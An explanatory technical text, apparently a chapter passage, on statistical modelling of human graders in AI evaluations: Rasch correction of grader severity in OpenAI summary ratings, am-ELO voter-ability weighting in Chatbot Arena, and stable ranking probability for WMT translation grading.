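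Graders can also differ in how much of the scale they use. Centrality is a tendency to avoid the ends, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish allow for it by giving each grader their own thresholds. They measure it by the standard deviation of those thresholds, which is larger for graders who avoid the ends. If the thresholds in the example were −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, a grader of average severity would give the output the top grade 12% of the time instead of 47%.

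### Why graders must overlap

If Ana and Ben graded different outputs, and Ana's grades average 4 while Ben's average 5, Ana may be more severe or the outputs she graded may be worse. We can't tell which from the grades alone, because adding one logit to Ana's severity and one to the quality of everything she graded leaves every probability unchanged.

Outputs that two people both graded can show which of them is more severe, because any consistent difference between their grades on those outputs must come from the graders. Two graders can also be compared indirectly. If Ana and Chloe grade some of the same outputs, and Chloe and Ben grade others in common, the model can compare Ana with Ben through Chloe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five graders per output, but warn that this is not enough if one group of people grades a set of outputs that nobody else grades.

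When graders share no outputs, an analyst has to assume that they all received outputs of similar average quality. Standardising each grader's scores relies on the same assumption. Random assignment makes the assumption reasonable for people who graded many outputs.

### The change at the top

The grades come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained language models on Reddit posts to write summaries that people prefer, then tested them on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Paid graders scored each news summary from 1 to 7 for coverage of the article, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

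Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed 6,312 ratings by 15 graders of summaries from 19 sources. One source was human-written summaries, another copied the first three sentences of the article, and the other 17 were language models, several of them the same model with a different randomness setting. Each rating appears to be one person's four scores for one summary. OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), which documents the data, shows records in that form, and the test table in Baselight's copy of the data, *openai summarization corpus*, also has 6,312 rows.

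Agreement between graders was modest. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured it with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. They attribute the low values to the many 7s, since kappa can be low when nearly all grades are the same. On accuracy, two graders gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

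Stiennon and colleagues published the raw averages for overall quality. T5, a language model from Google, had 11 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

| Source of summaries | Average length (characters) | Average overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
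| Model trained on human-written news summaries, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-feedback model, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Human-feedback model, 1.3 billion | 166 | 4.86 |

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish averaged all four scores and also found T5 first among the models, followed by the model trained on news summaries and then the larger human-feedback model. After the Rasch correction, both human-feedback models ranked above every other model and the human-written summaries, and T5 came next.

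Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because their graders were lenient, and others had looked weak because their graders were unusually harsh or kept unusually close to the middle of the scale. Most graders' estimated severities were near zero. Three graders (R02, R06 and R08) were consistently lenient and three (R04, R10 and R12) were mostly severe. R10 also kept to the middle of the scale. R10 was one of the graders of the larger human-feedback model, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute that model's low raw score partly to R10's grading.

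### How far severity could move the order

Grader severity could favour T5 only if lenient graders evaluated a larger share of T5's summaries than of the human-feedback models' summaries. According to the paper, most graders evaluated all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh grader who did this would lower every system's average, so the ranking should stay the same. The earlier derivation for balanced grading showed this for pass/fail grades.

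Judging by the counts, the grading seems to have been less balanced than this. If one grader had scored all 19 summaries of all 639 articles, there would be 12,141 records, almost twice the actual number. At most 332 articles can have grades for all 19 summaries, so some imbalance is possible.

The imbalance in grader assignment would have to be large to explain T5's lead. Suppose that severe graders score every summary two points lower than lenient ones do. If T5 and the larger human-feedback model are equally good, T5's raw lead of 0.67 would require the share of summaries graded by severe graders to be 34 percentage points higher for that model than for T5. For the smaller model, which trails T5 by 1.06, the difference would have to be 53 percentage points. If severe and lenient graders differ by only one point, no assignment of graders could produce the smaller model's full deficit.

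A two-point difference between trained people's average scores would be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared pairs of trained graders on sets of student essays and found that their average scores differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the scoring range, or about 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 7. On the same essays, the average scores of a panel of AI judges were spread over 15% to 33% of the range, or up to two points on that scale.

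OpenAI's graders were freelancers and contract workers rather than career examiners, and their score distributions visibly differ, so they may vary more in severity than essay markers do. But Stiennon and colleagues trained them, kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough, and dismissed the weakest. How often R10 graded each system would be more informative than R10's severity alone.

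The raw gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Each system has about 330 records. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two systems' averages has a standard error of about 0.12, less than a fifth of T5's lead over the larger human-feedback model.

### Nineteen separate scales

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model separately for each of the 19 systems, so each fit has its own estimates of the graders' severity. This weakens the comparison between systems, which the correction is meant to improve.

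A Rasch scale has no natural zero. Raising every output's quality and every grader's severity by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst must fix the zero point, usually by setting the average severity or the average quality to zero. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't state their choice, but they presumably set average severity to zero, because setting average quality to zero in each fit would have left the 19 systems practically tied.

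Suppose X and Y both have a true quality of 1. Graders with severities of 0 and 1 judge X, while graders with severities of 1 and 2 judge Y. If each system's grades are fit separately, with the average severity set to zero, X's estimated quality is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and Y's is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Y appears one logit worse because its graders were harsher, which is the distortion the model should remove. A single fit to all the grades would avoid this, because the grader with severity 1 judged both systems and so links the two panels.

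The 19 zeros would match if the same people graded every system and were, on average, equally severe towards each. But individual graders' estimated severity varied between systems, partly because of noise and perhaps partly because of real differences in severity. The separate fits cannot show whether the graders as a group were harsher towards one system, because each fit sets their average severity to zero.

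*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) faced the same problem when comparing a scale based on human grades of hate speech with one based on AI grades. The paper notes that difficulties from separate fits are not directly comparable, and shifts one scale until a chosen question has the same difficulty on both. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not report making this adjustment.

Fitting the model to each system separately also loses most of the overlap between graders. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that the graders are sufficiently linked because some graded the same summaries and some graded different summaries of the same article. But each system has only one summary per article, so within one system's data, graders are linked only by grading the same summary. Across all systems, 371 summaries had at least two graders, or about 20 per system. If each of those had exactly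 two, about 94% of all summaries had only one.

Linking 15 graders takes at least 14 shared summaries. If 20 shared summaries went to random pairs of graders, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one grader shared none with anyone else. Estimating that grader's severity would then require assuming that the summaries they graded were of typical quality.

The analysis also estimates many numbers from little data. A seven-point scale has six thresholds per grader, so each fit with 15 graders estimates about 90 thresholds, and all 19 fits together estimate about 1,700. Each grader has on average only 22 records per system, few of them with low scores, so the lower thresholds are especially uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that many of the centrality estimates may be noisy.

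They also tried a joint model with an added term for the system, because systems can differ in quality, variability and how hard they are to grade. They could not estimate this model, probably because every summary belongs to exactly one system. Adding a logit to a system's term and subtracting one from the quality of each of its summaries leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the data cannot separate the two.

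A Rasch model can be used to rank systems without including a term for the system. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a single Rasch model, with no such term, to eight people's grades of 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems. The model estimates the quality of each summary, and averaging those estimates by system would rank all 16 on one scale.

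### Two other possible causes of the new order

Part of the change appeared without any correction for graders. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the partial credit model, a simpler Rasch-type model with no grader terms. The larger human-feedback model overtook the model trained on news summaries under that model too, so severity estimates cannot have caused this part of the change.

The separate fits or the change from grades to logits may have caused it. Near the top of a scale, a small difference in average grade corresponds to a large difference in quality. Suppose a single grader has a severity of 0 and the thresholds are −1 and 1, as before. Half of X's outputs have a quality of 5 and half have a quality of 0, while all of Y's have a quality of 2. X's average quality is higher, at 2.5 against 2, but its average grade is lower, at 2.49 against 2.71, even though one perfectly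 consistent person graded everything. OpenAI's graders gave many 7s, so this effect could be substantial.

One remedy is to convert the corrected estimates back to the original scale. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does this for essays scored by 12 graders and calls the results fair average scores. In the example, X's fair average would be 2.49 and Y's 2.71. Because these are on the original scale, any remaining change in order could not come from a change of units.

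Length is another possible cause. The human-feedback models' news summaries were little more than half as long as T5's, and longer summaries tended to get higher grades for coverage. According to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the larger human-feedback model scores above the human-written summaries when length is held constant. Adjusting for length thus gives an order similar to the one from correcting for grader severity.

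The length adjustment is an extrapolation. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that the larger model's grade rises by 0.87 for every 100 extra characters. At 314 characters, the average length of the human-written summaries, its grade would rise from 5.25 to about 6.5. But 314 characters is about 4.6 standard deviations above the model's average length, so the data contain hardly any model summaries long enough to test this.

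Length could also affect the severity estimates. Suppose R10 cares more than other graders about coverage, and so gives short summaries lower grades. In a separate fit for an AI system that writes short summaries, R10 will look severe, and the correction will raise that system's score. This would be a mistake if short summaries that omit something deserve lower grades. The statistical model can't determine whether they do, and corrects for R10's standard as a bias either way.

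### What a joint analysis would have to show

Researchers could test the severity explanation without a Rasch model. They could take every case in which one person graded both T5's and a human-feedback model's summary of the same article, subtract one grade from the other, and average the differences. The subtraction removes a grader's constant severity, and centrality can shrink a difference but cannot reverse it.

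If T5 still leads the larger model by about 0.67, grader severity did not produce its raw lead. If the lead disappears, that supports Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's explanation. With a standard deviation of two points, 100 such pairs would give a standard error of 0.2, small enough to distinguish a lead of 0.67 from no lead. OpenAI's public records identify the article, the system and the grader, so anyone could run this test.

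A joint Rasch model could also use the remaining grades. It would estimate one severity for each grader from all 19 systems together, with the 371 shared summaries as links. The human-feedback models would have to stay ahead on fair averages, with or without R10, by more than the uncertainty in both the summaries and the graders' severities. The joint model should then include a term for each combination of grader and system, to test whether graders were harsher towards some systems than others. Sachdeva and Boudol use similar terms to test whether AI graders' severity depends on the group a comment targets.

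The analysis would also need to check for changes over time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI study, found that absolute scores drifted as graders adjusted to the outputs of a changing model. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends monitoring severity for drift. If people graded some systems mostly in early batches and others mostly in late ones, a single severity estimate per person would not be enough. Stiennon and colleagues repeated a standard comparison in most batches and saw little change, but this tested people's preferences between pairs of summaries, not their scores out of seven.

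Checks of model fit compare each grade with the model's prediction. The usual statistics, infit and outfit, average the squared differences after scaling them so that the expected value is 1. Outfit counts all grades equally, while infit gives more weight to grades that the model predicts will vary more. A grader with a value well above 1 is more erratic than the model predicts, and one with a value well below 1 is suspiciously predictable.

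In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) applied these statistics to 15 veterinary experts who rated how much harm a wrong claim could do. Three experts rated each claim. The experts' severities were similar but their thresholds differed substantially. One practitioner agreed poorly with several others, yet all 15 had infit and outfit values close to 1. That practitioner apparently used the scale differently but consistently, so it made sense to correct the grades instead of discounting them.

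Their data also show that severity is easier to measure than quality. Reliability, which is roughly the share of an estimate's variation that is not error, was 0.99 for the severity of the experts, who gave about 800 ratings each, and 0.76 for the quality of the claims, which had three ratings each. Most of OpenAI's news summaries have four scores from a single person, so all four may be wrong if that person misread the article.

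Cong and colleagues found a reliability of 0.86 for summaries with human grades, and the average and spread of the residuals were close to expected. They repeated their main comparisons without the graders whose infit or outfit was below 0.5 or above 1.5 and reached the same conclusions.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked whether the four criteria measure a single quality, and found that they approximately do. They report no infit or outfit values. Because each system was fitted separately, these values would not have revealed a grader who was harsh towards only one system. The fit would have treated that harshness as the grader's severity for that system, leaving no unexplained difference. They describe their results as a "proof-of-concept" and call for a larger sample with more criteria. A single fit to the existing grades could put the 19 separate scales on a common zero, which collecting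 more grades would not do.

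## Arena votes: estimating each voter's ability

An arena is a public website that ranks AI systems by visitors' votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, works. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two systems side by side, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site chooses the two systems and hides their names until after the vote.

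Visitors write their own prompts, so two people hardly ever judge the same pair of answers. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, state that every prompt in Arena, the site's current name, receives one vote, so there is no majority to take on an item. A voter's ability can therefore be estimated from the votes alone only by comparing that person's votes with the ranking produced from everyone's votes. The am-ELO method does this and weights voters accordingly. It predicts votes slightly better than an unweighted ranking, but there is little evidence that it ranks systems better, and it can wrongly rate people with unusual needs as poor judges.

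### Elo scores and the Bradley-Terry model

Arenas report scores on the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give the formula for two players with ratings R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R of B − R of A)/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%. This is the same Bradley-Terry formula used earlier for MT-Bench, but in different units, and one unit of strength in that formula equals about 174 Elo points.

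Elo and Bradley-Terry differ in how they estimate the scores. Elo updates them after each vote. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where P is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K is a constant, often 32. Suppose X and Y both start at 1,000 and each beats the other once. If X wins first, the scores become 1,016 and 984. Y is then predicted to be slightly less likely to win, so its win earns 17.5 points instead of 16, and Y finishes about three points ahead. If Y wins first, X finishes ahead, so the same two votes produce different rankings depending on their order, with the later win counting for more.

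That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for a fixed version of an AI model. The Bradley-Terry model instead finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes at once, so the order of the votes has no effect, and X and Y tie. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the arena now uses Bradley-Terry scores rescaled to Elo's range, although people still often call them Elo scores. The arena counts a tie as half a win for each side.

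Both methods give each system a single score, which can't represent every pattern of preferences. Lanctot and colleagues note that if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the three systems get the same rating. Voters with different needs can produce such a cycle even if each voter is perfectly consistent.

### Adding an ability for each voter

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add one number for each voter. The voter's ability, a, multiplies the difference between the two systems' scores θ:

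P(voter chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ of A − θ of B))).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a voter with an ability of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, one with an ability of 0 chooses at random, and one with an ability of −2 chooses B 88% of the time.

The fitting procedure adjusts the scores repeatedly. Each vote contributes a × (result − P) to the adjustment of A's score, where the result is 1 if the voter chose A and 0 if they chose B.

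| Voter's ability | Chance of choosing A | Pull of a vote for A on A's score | Pull of a vote for B on A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (high) | 0.88 | +0.24 | −1.76 |
| 1 (typical) | 0.73 | +0.27 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 (negative) | 0.12 | −1.76 | +0.24 |

An able voter's surprising vote therefore counts more than twice as much as a typical voter's, while a voter with zero ability has no influence. A vote from someone with negative ability counts in reverse, so voting for B raises A's score.

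This is closely related to the log-odds weights for graders of known accuracy. Here, the log-odds equal the voter's ability times the gap between the two systems, so a voter's weight also depends on how far apart the systems are.

The method estimates each voter's ability from the votes, together with the scores. Liu and colleagues prove that if two voters judge the same pairs, the one whose choices better match the score differences gets the higher ability. Ability therefore measures how well a voter agrees with the final ranking.

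The votes alone can't determine whether that ranking runs from best to worst or from worst to best. Reversing the sign of every score and every ability leaves each product, and so each probability, unchanged. The votes therefore fit the correct ranking with able voters exactly as well as the reverse ranking with voters who tend to prefer the worse system. The Dawid-Skene model has the same problem when pass and fail swap meanings. Doubling every score and halving every ability also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

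Liu and colleagues fix both the direction and the scale by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, which assumes that most voters are responsible. When they dropped this requirement and ran the calculation from five random starting points, two runs gave one order and three gave its exact reverse.

Estimating a voter's ability also requires a fairly long record. If someone has voted three times, always for the higher-scoring system, a larger ability always fits their votes better than a smaller one, so the estimate is infinite, just as a perfect score on a short test led to an infinite weight. Estimates from short records are imprecise even when the votes are mixed. If a voter's true ability is 1 and all the pairs they see differ by 1 in score, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 after 10 votes and 0.3 after 50. Ten votes therefore can't reliably distinguish a typical voter from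 one who clicks at random. Liu and colleagues leave out voters until they have cast at least 50 votes.

### Results from 42 voters

Keeping only voters who cast at least 50 votes excludes most of an arena's voters. The data came from Chatbot Arena between April and June 2023 and contain about 33,000 votes from some 13,000 internet addresses. Only 42 voters, about 0.3%, met the threshold. They cast 4,321 votes on 20 systems, or 13% of the total. Any ranking from these votes, whatever the method, reflects the judgments of the site's heaviest users.

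Liu and colleagues compared three methods: the traditional Elo update, averaged over 1,000 random orders of the votes; m-ELO, which fits all the votes at once and is essentially the Bradley-Terry model; and am-ELO, which also estimates each voter's ability. Comparing the first two shows the effect of dropping the sequential update, and comparing the last two shows the effect of modelling voters.

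| Method | Fits all votes at once | Estimates voters' abilities | Squared error of predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | no | no | 0.1238 | 0.7492 |
| m-ELO | yes | no | 0.1234 | 0.7503 |
| am-ELO | yes | yes | 0.1208 | 0.7581 |

AUC measures how well the predicted probabilities separate wins from losses, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Modelling voters accounts for nearly nine tenths of the improvement in AUC, but that gain is only 0.008, about the same size as the uncertainty of 0.007 that the paper gives for each figure. Better vote predictions also may not improve the ranking. If a model includes an estimate that a certain voter clicks at random, it can produce more sensible probabilities for that voter's choices without changing any system's rank.

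The paper explains only one change of rank. Traditional Elo ranks one small chat model, Koala-13B, above another, Vicuna-7B, while m-ELO and am-ELO both rank Vicuna higher. Liu and colleagues prefer the second order because Vicuna lost fewer votes to both stronger and weaker systems, and they say Elo gives Koala too much credit for its many wins over weak ones. Since m-ELO treats all voters alike, the change must come from fitting all the votes at once, not from estimating voters' abilities.

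The stronger evidence for estimating abilities comes from simulations. Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to half of the 42 voters and checked how much each method's ranking changed. One test turned all of a voter's results into ties, which hardly affected any ranking. The others reversed the results, partly randomised them, or mixed the kinds of change, and in these tests am-ELO's rankings changed only about 30% as much as those of the other two methods. Elo and m-ELO performed alike, so this gain comes from modelling voters.

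The estimated abilities were also good for identifying the altered voters. A cut-off of zero gave an F1 score of 90%, and a cut-off of 0.005, about a fifth of the average ability, gave 95%. F1 is high only if a method catches most of the altered voters and rarely flags anyone else.

However, the "random" test simulated voters who favour the weaker system on average, not voters who click at random. It changed each win to a tie half the time and a loss the other half, so a negative ability is the correct estimate. A voter who clicks at random has a true ability of zero, and their estimate would fall below zero only about half the time. With 100 votes on pairs that differ by 1 in score, the higher cut-off would catch about 85% of these voters, so the idea still works for people who vote a lot. The tests also measure stability rather than accuracy, because they compare each ranking with the one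 from the unaltered votes, which may itself be wrong.

### How much careless and hostile votes matter

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, estimated the effect of careless voting on a larger release of about 55,000 arena votes on 64 systems. They replaced a share of the votes with random ones and tracked the ranks of three systems, originally 21st, 36th and 39th. With 1% or 5% random votes, none moved more than two places. With 10%, one rose five places, one fell five and one did not move.

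Noise should move systems in opposite directions. If a tenth of all votes are random, a system that would otherwise win 60% of its comparisons wins 59%. This narrows every gap without favouring any system, so systems change places mainly where their scores were already close. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true share of careless votes.

Hostile votes all push in one direction, so they have a larger effect. When they made up 10% of the data, all three systems rose by at least four places. Fleisig and colleagues tested 55 systems and found that hostile votes making up to about 10% of the data could raise a system by as many as 20 places, and 23 systems rose more than ten. Rises of two or three places often took less than 2% of the votes.

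The top of the ranking can depend on even fewer votes. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 votes to change the leader on MT-Bench, but only 2 of 57,477 votes to change it in the arena. The two leaders were both versions of GPT-4, and in each removed vote the second-placed version had lost to a system ranked below 40th. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three well-chosen votes also changed the leader, but that changing up to 30 votes at random hardly affected Kendall's tau for the whole ranking. These results mean that the first two places were practically tied, not that the entire ranking is arbitrary.

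Ability weights could make such a tie more or less fragile. A vote for a weak system over a strong one already shifts the scores a lot, and it shifts them more if the voter has a high ability. am-ELO would give extra weight to two ordinary mistakes if they came from people who usually agree with the ranking.

Zhao and colleagues list other defences that arenas have: checks for automated visitors, daily vote limits, and comparisons of each visitor's votes with past voting patterns. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) considers manipulation fixable and recommends verifying voters' identities, limiting how fast they vote, and improving detection. Am-ELO can't replace these measures because it produces no usable estimate of ability for voters with short records.

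### When disagreement looks like poor judgement

The main objection to am-ELO is that it will give low or negative abilities to people who want something different from the majority. However carefully they vote, they will disagree with the overall ranking, and the method's definition of ability penalizes that disagreement. Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that their measure mainly captures how sharply voters distinguish between AI systems and how consistent they are with other voters.

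Weighting votes by estimated ability can change the order of systems. Suppose 70% of voters find X and Y about equally useful and choose Y 55% of the time. The other 30% need something that only X does well, and choose X 90% of the time. X wins 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 58.5% of the votes, so an unweighted ranking puts X first. But suppose the minority's votes on other systems fit the overall ranking so poorly that their estimated ability is zero. Then only the majority's votes count, and Y comes first.

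The minority may also be the better judges. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give an example with three answers to a coding question: one correct but terse, one polished but with a fatal bug, and one incomplete. A coding expert prefers the correct answer, while two general-purpose judges prefer the polished one. When their votes are pooled, the correct answer beats the polished one only 31% of the time, and more votes would only make this wrong result look more certain. All three judges fit the consensus equally well overall, so estimating a single ability for each judge doesn't help.

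Real voters seem to differ in what they want. Fradkin and colleagues analysed 128,317 arena votes and estimated that people vary widely in how much they value accuracy and how much they like long answers or tables. They used these estimates to simulate choosing the best of ten systems' answers for each prompt. Choices based on the prompt alone won against the best single system 54% of the time, and choices that also used the person's tastes won 65% of the time. These figures are predictions from a statistical model that assumes the person's tastes are fully known, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between voters reflects differences in taste, not just carelessness.

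Differences between languages are another likely source. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, ranked 52 systems separately by language and language family, using about 89,000 decisive votes. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but last among voters who used Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. If Grok-4 really is worse in those languages, these voters judged it correctly, but a method that compares them with a mostly English-speaking majority would rate them as inaccurate.

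Such differences are easy to overstate, though. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used the same 2023 data as am-ELO to rank the systems separately for each of 115 people with at least 25 votes. The correlation between a person's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with Elo scores and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. They conclude that the overall ranking fails most users. But both figures come from the same votes, so the gap between them must come from the calculation, not from people's tastes.

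Short records could explain much of the rest. These people averaged about 59 prompts each, so each person saw each of the 20 systems about six times. Suppose everyone had identical preferences and the systems' true win rates had a standard deviation of 0.15. A win rate observed over six votes has a standard error of about 0.2, which would lower the expected correlation from 1 to about 0.6.

### Separating carelessness from disagreement

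A low ability estimate shows only that a voter disagrees with the consensus, and finding out why takes other evidence. Defenders of weighting can fairly reply that some votes are careless and that a long record can reveal it.

One option is to ask the same question twice. A person with unusual but settled preferences should choose the same answer again, while someone who clicks at random will repeat their choice about half the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones.

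So conscientious people also contradict themselves fairly often. If we ignore ties and assume all the comparisons were equally clear, a repeat rate of 68% means each choice matches the person's settled preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). An arena therefore can't learn much about any one voter from a few repeated questions. It would need about 45 repeats per person to recognise four in five honest voters while passing only one in twenty random clickers. It would need fewer if it used pairs with an obvious difference.

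In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were. The researchers' checks included repeating some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed, and adding pairs of identical answers. People gave the identical pairs the top similarity score in 31 of 32 cases. An arena could also include identical pairs, since an attentive voter should declare them a tie.

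Agreement between voters on single answers is a less useful test. Zhao and colleagues recruited four motivated computer science students, gave them clear criteria and unlimited time, and had them compare answers to open-ended questions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several graders), ranged from −0.12, slightly below chance, to 0.27. A filter based on agreement would have removed conscientious people. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing voters' whole rankings of the systems instead, since people tend to agree more about systems than about individual answers. That would help find random clickers, but a minority of voters who consistently share different preferences would still stand out.

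A better test is whether the dissenters agree with one another. An analyst could rank the systems using half of a group's votes and then predict the other half. If the group's own ranking predicts those votes better than the overall ranking does, its members share real preferences. A ranking from random clickers would predict nothing, because they have no shared preferences. Moondra and colleagues found that rankings by language fit their own groups' votes much better than the overall ranking did, but they tested each ranking on the votes used to produce it. This inflates the fit for small groups, some of which had only about 50 votes for 52 systems. The data also didn't identify voters, so the researchers could not separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency.

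Yu and colleagues' model estimates each judge's ability, as am-ELO does, and adds a term for patterns of disagreement that several judges may share. The researchers tested predictions on votes they had held back, and the table shows the share that each method predicted correctly. UltraFeedback is a public collection of preferences between AI answers, and the last data set is the researchers' own.

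| Data set | All judges equal | One ability per judge | Ability plus shared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| MT-Bench | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| In-house | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Estimating one ability per judge added almost nothing, which fits the small gain in the am-ELO experiment. Allowing for shared disagreement added six to eight points on the three public data sets. The judges Yu and colleagues show in their Chatbot Arena analysis are AI models, so these figures may not carry over to human visitors.

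Estimating a single ability per judge can still help. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, six judges were reliable on mathematics and three on coding, and all were nearly random outside their own subject. Treating all judges equally recovered the correct ranking in none of the 50 runs, estimating one ability per judge recovered it in 35, and the fuller model recovered it in 48. But each simulated judge made 4,800 comparisons, nearly 50 times as many as the average voter in the am-ELO data.

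None of these tests reliably identifies hostile voters, who can be as consistent as anyone and may agree closely with each other. Yu and colleagues warn that severe coordinated bias may also distort their consensus. Hostile voters may be identifiable from their preferences. Voters who like short answers should tend to favour any system that writes them, whereas voters campaigning for one system should favour it even when its answers lack the qualities they otherwise choose.

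The 2023 arena data contain about two and a half votes per visitor, too few to run any of these checks on most individuals. An arena could still apply the prediction test to larger groups, such as voters who write in the same language, and publish a separate ranking for each group that passes.

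## Translation: repeating the same evaluation

Unlike an arena, an evaluator who hires graders can decide who grades which answers. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested how such decisions affect the chance that a repeated evaluation gives the same ranking. Rankings were much more repeatable when, for each document, the same person graded every system's translation. With that arrangement, adjusting the scores for differences between graders added little.

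### Marking errors instead of giving scores

The translations came from the 2022 competition of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Fifteen systems translated 181 English documents into German and 13 translated them into Chinese, counting a set of human translations in each language as a system. Seven professional translators graded the German and six graded the Chinese. Three people graded each document, each grading every system's translation of it. Together they gave nearly 140,000 grades, each for a single segment, which is usually one sentence long.

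The graders used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which people mark errors rather than give scores. For each error, the grader highlights the faulty words, picks a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and labels the error major or minor. A formula converts the marks into penalty points. A system's score is its average penalty per segment, so lower is better.

Graders who mark errors can still differ in how severely they grade. If a translation loses five points for a major error and one for a minor error, two graders who find the same error can differ by four points. Riley and colleagues suspect that most of the differences between their graders came from severity, and few from graders doing the task wrongly.

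The researchers measured how well pairs of graders agreed on the order of the systems, first on single documents and then over all the documents that both had graded.

| Kendall's tau between two graders' rankings | English-German | English-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Single documents, on average | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.69 means that two graders put about 16 of the 105 pairs of German systems in opposite orders, and a tau of 0.85 means that they did so for about 6 of the 78 Chinese pairs. On a single document, graders disagreed about roughly a third of the pairs in each language.

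The graders of Chinese agreed less on single documents than the graders of German, but more overall. This may be partly because they shared more documents, which lets chance disagreements average out better. Two graders who overlapped had 90 or 91 documents in common for Chinese, but about 26 or 52 for German.

### Stable ranking probability

Riley and colleagues simulated repeated evaluations by drawing subsets of these grades, usually 250 times for each way of organising the work. They then compared the simulated evaluations in pairs. A pair passes if every system that is significantly better than another in the first evaluation also ranks above it in the second, whether or not the second difference is significant. Stable ranking probability is the share of ordered pairs that pass.

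Suppose three evaluations of systems X, Y and Z give these results.

| Evaluation | Ranking, best first | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | X over Y, X over Z |
| 2 | X, Z, Y | X over Y |
| 3 | Y, X, Z | Y over Z |

Three evaluations make six ordered pairs. Evaluation 1 followed by 2 passes, because X is still above both Y and Z. Evaluation 1 followed by 3 fails, because Y is now above X. Evaluation 3 followed by 1 passes, because the only significant difference in evaluation 3 was Y over Z, and Y is above Z in evaluation 1. Of the remaining pairs, 2 followed by 1 passes, while 2 followed by 3 and 3 followed by 2 fail. The stable ranking probability is therefore 3/6 = 0.5.

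The measure gives no partial credit. If an evaluation finds 60 significant differences, and each has an independent 99% chance of recurring, all 60 recur only 55% of the time. Riley and colleagues chose a strict measure because many of their systems were so far apart that nearly every simulated evaluation separated them. Those easy pairs dominate an average Kendall's tau, making changes among the close pairs hard to see. The strictness also makes improvements look large. With 60 differences, the measure rises from 0.30 to 0.60 when each difference's chance of recurring rises from 98.0% to 99.2%.

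An evaluation with no significant differences passes automatically, so a method too noisy to find any would score 1. This weakness probably doesn't affect the main results, because Riley and colleagues tried about a dozen measures of stability and all led to the same recommendations.

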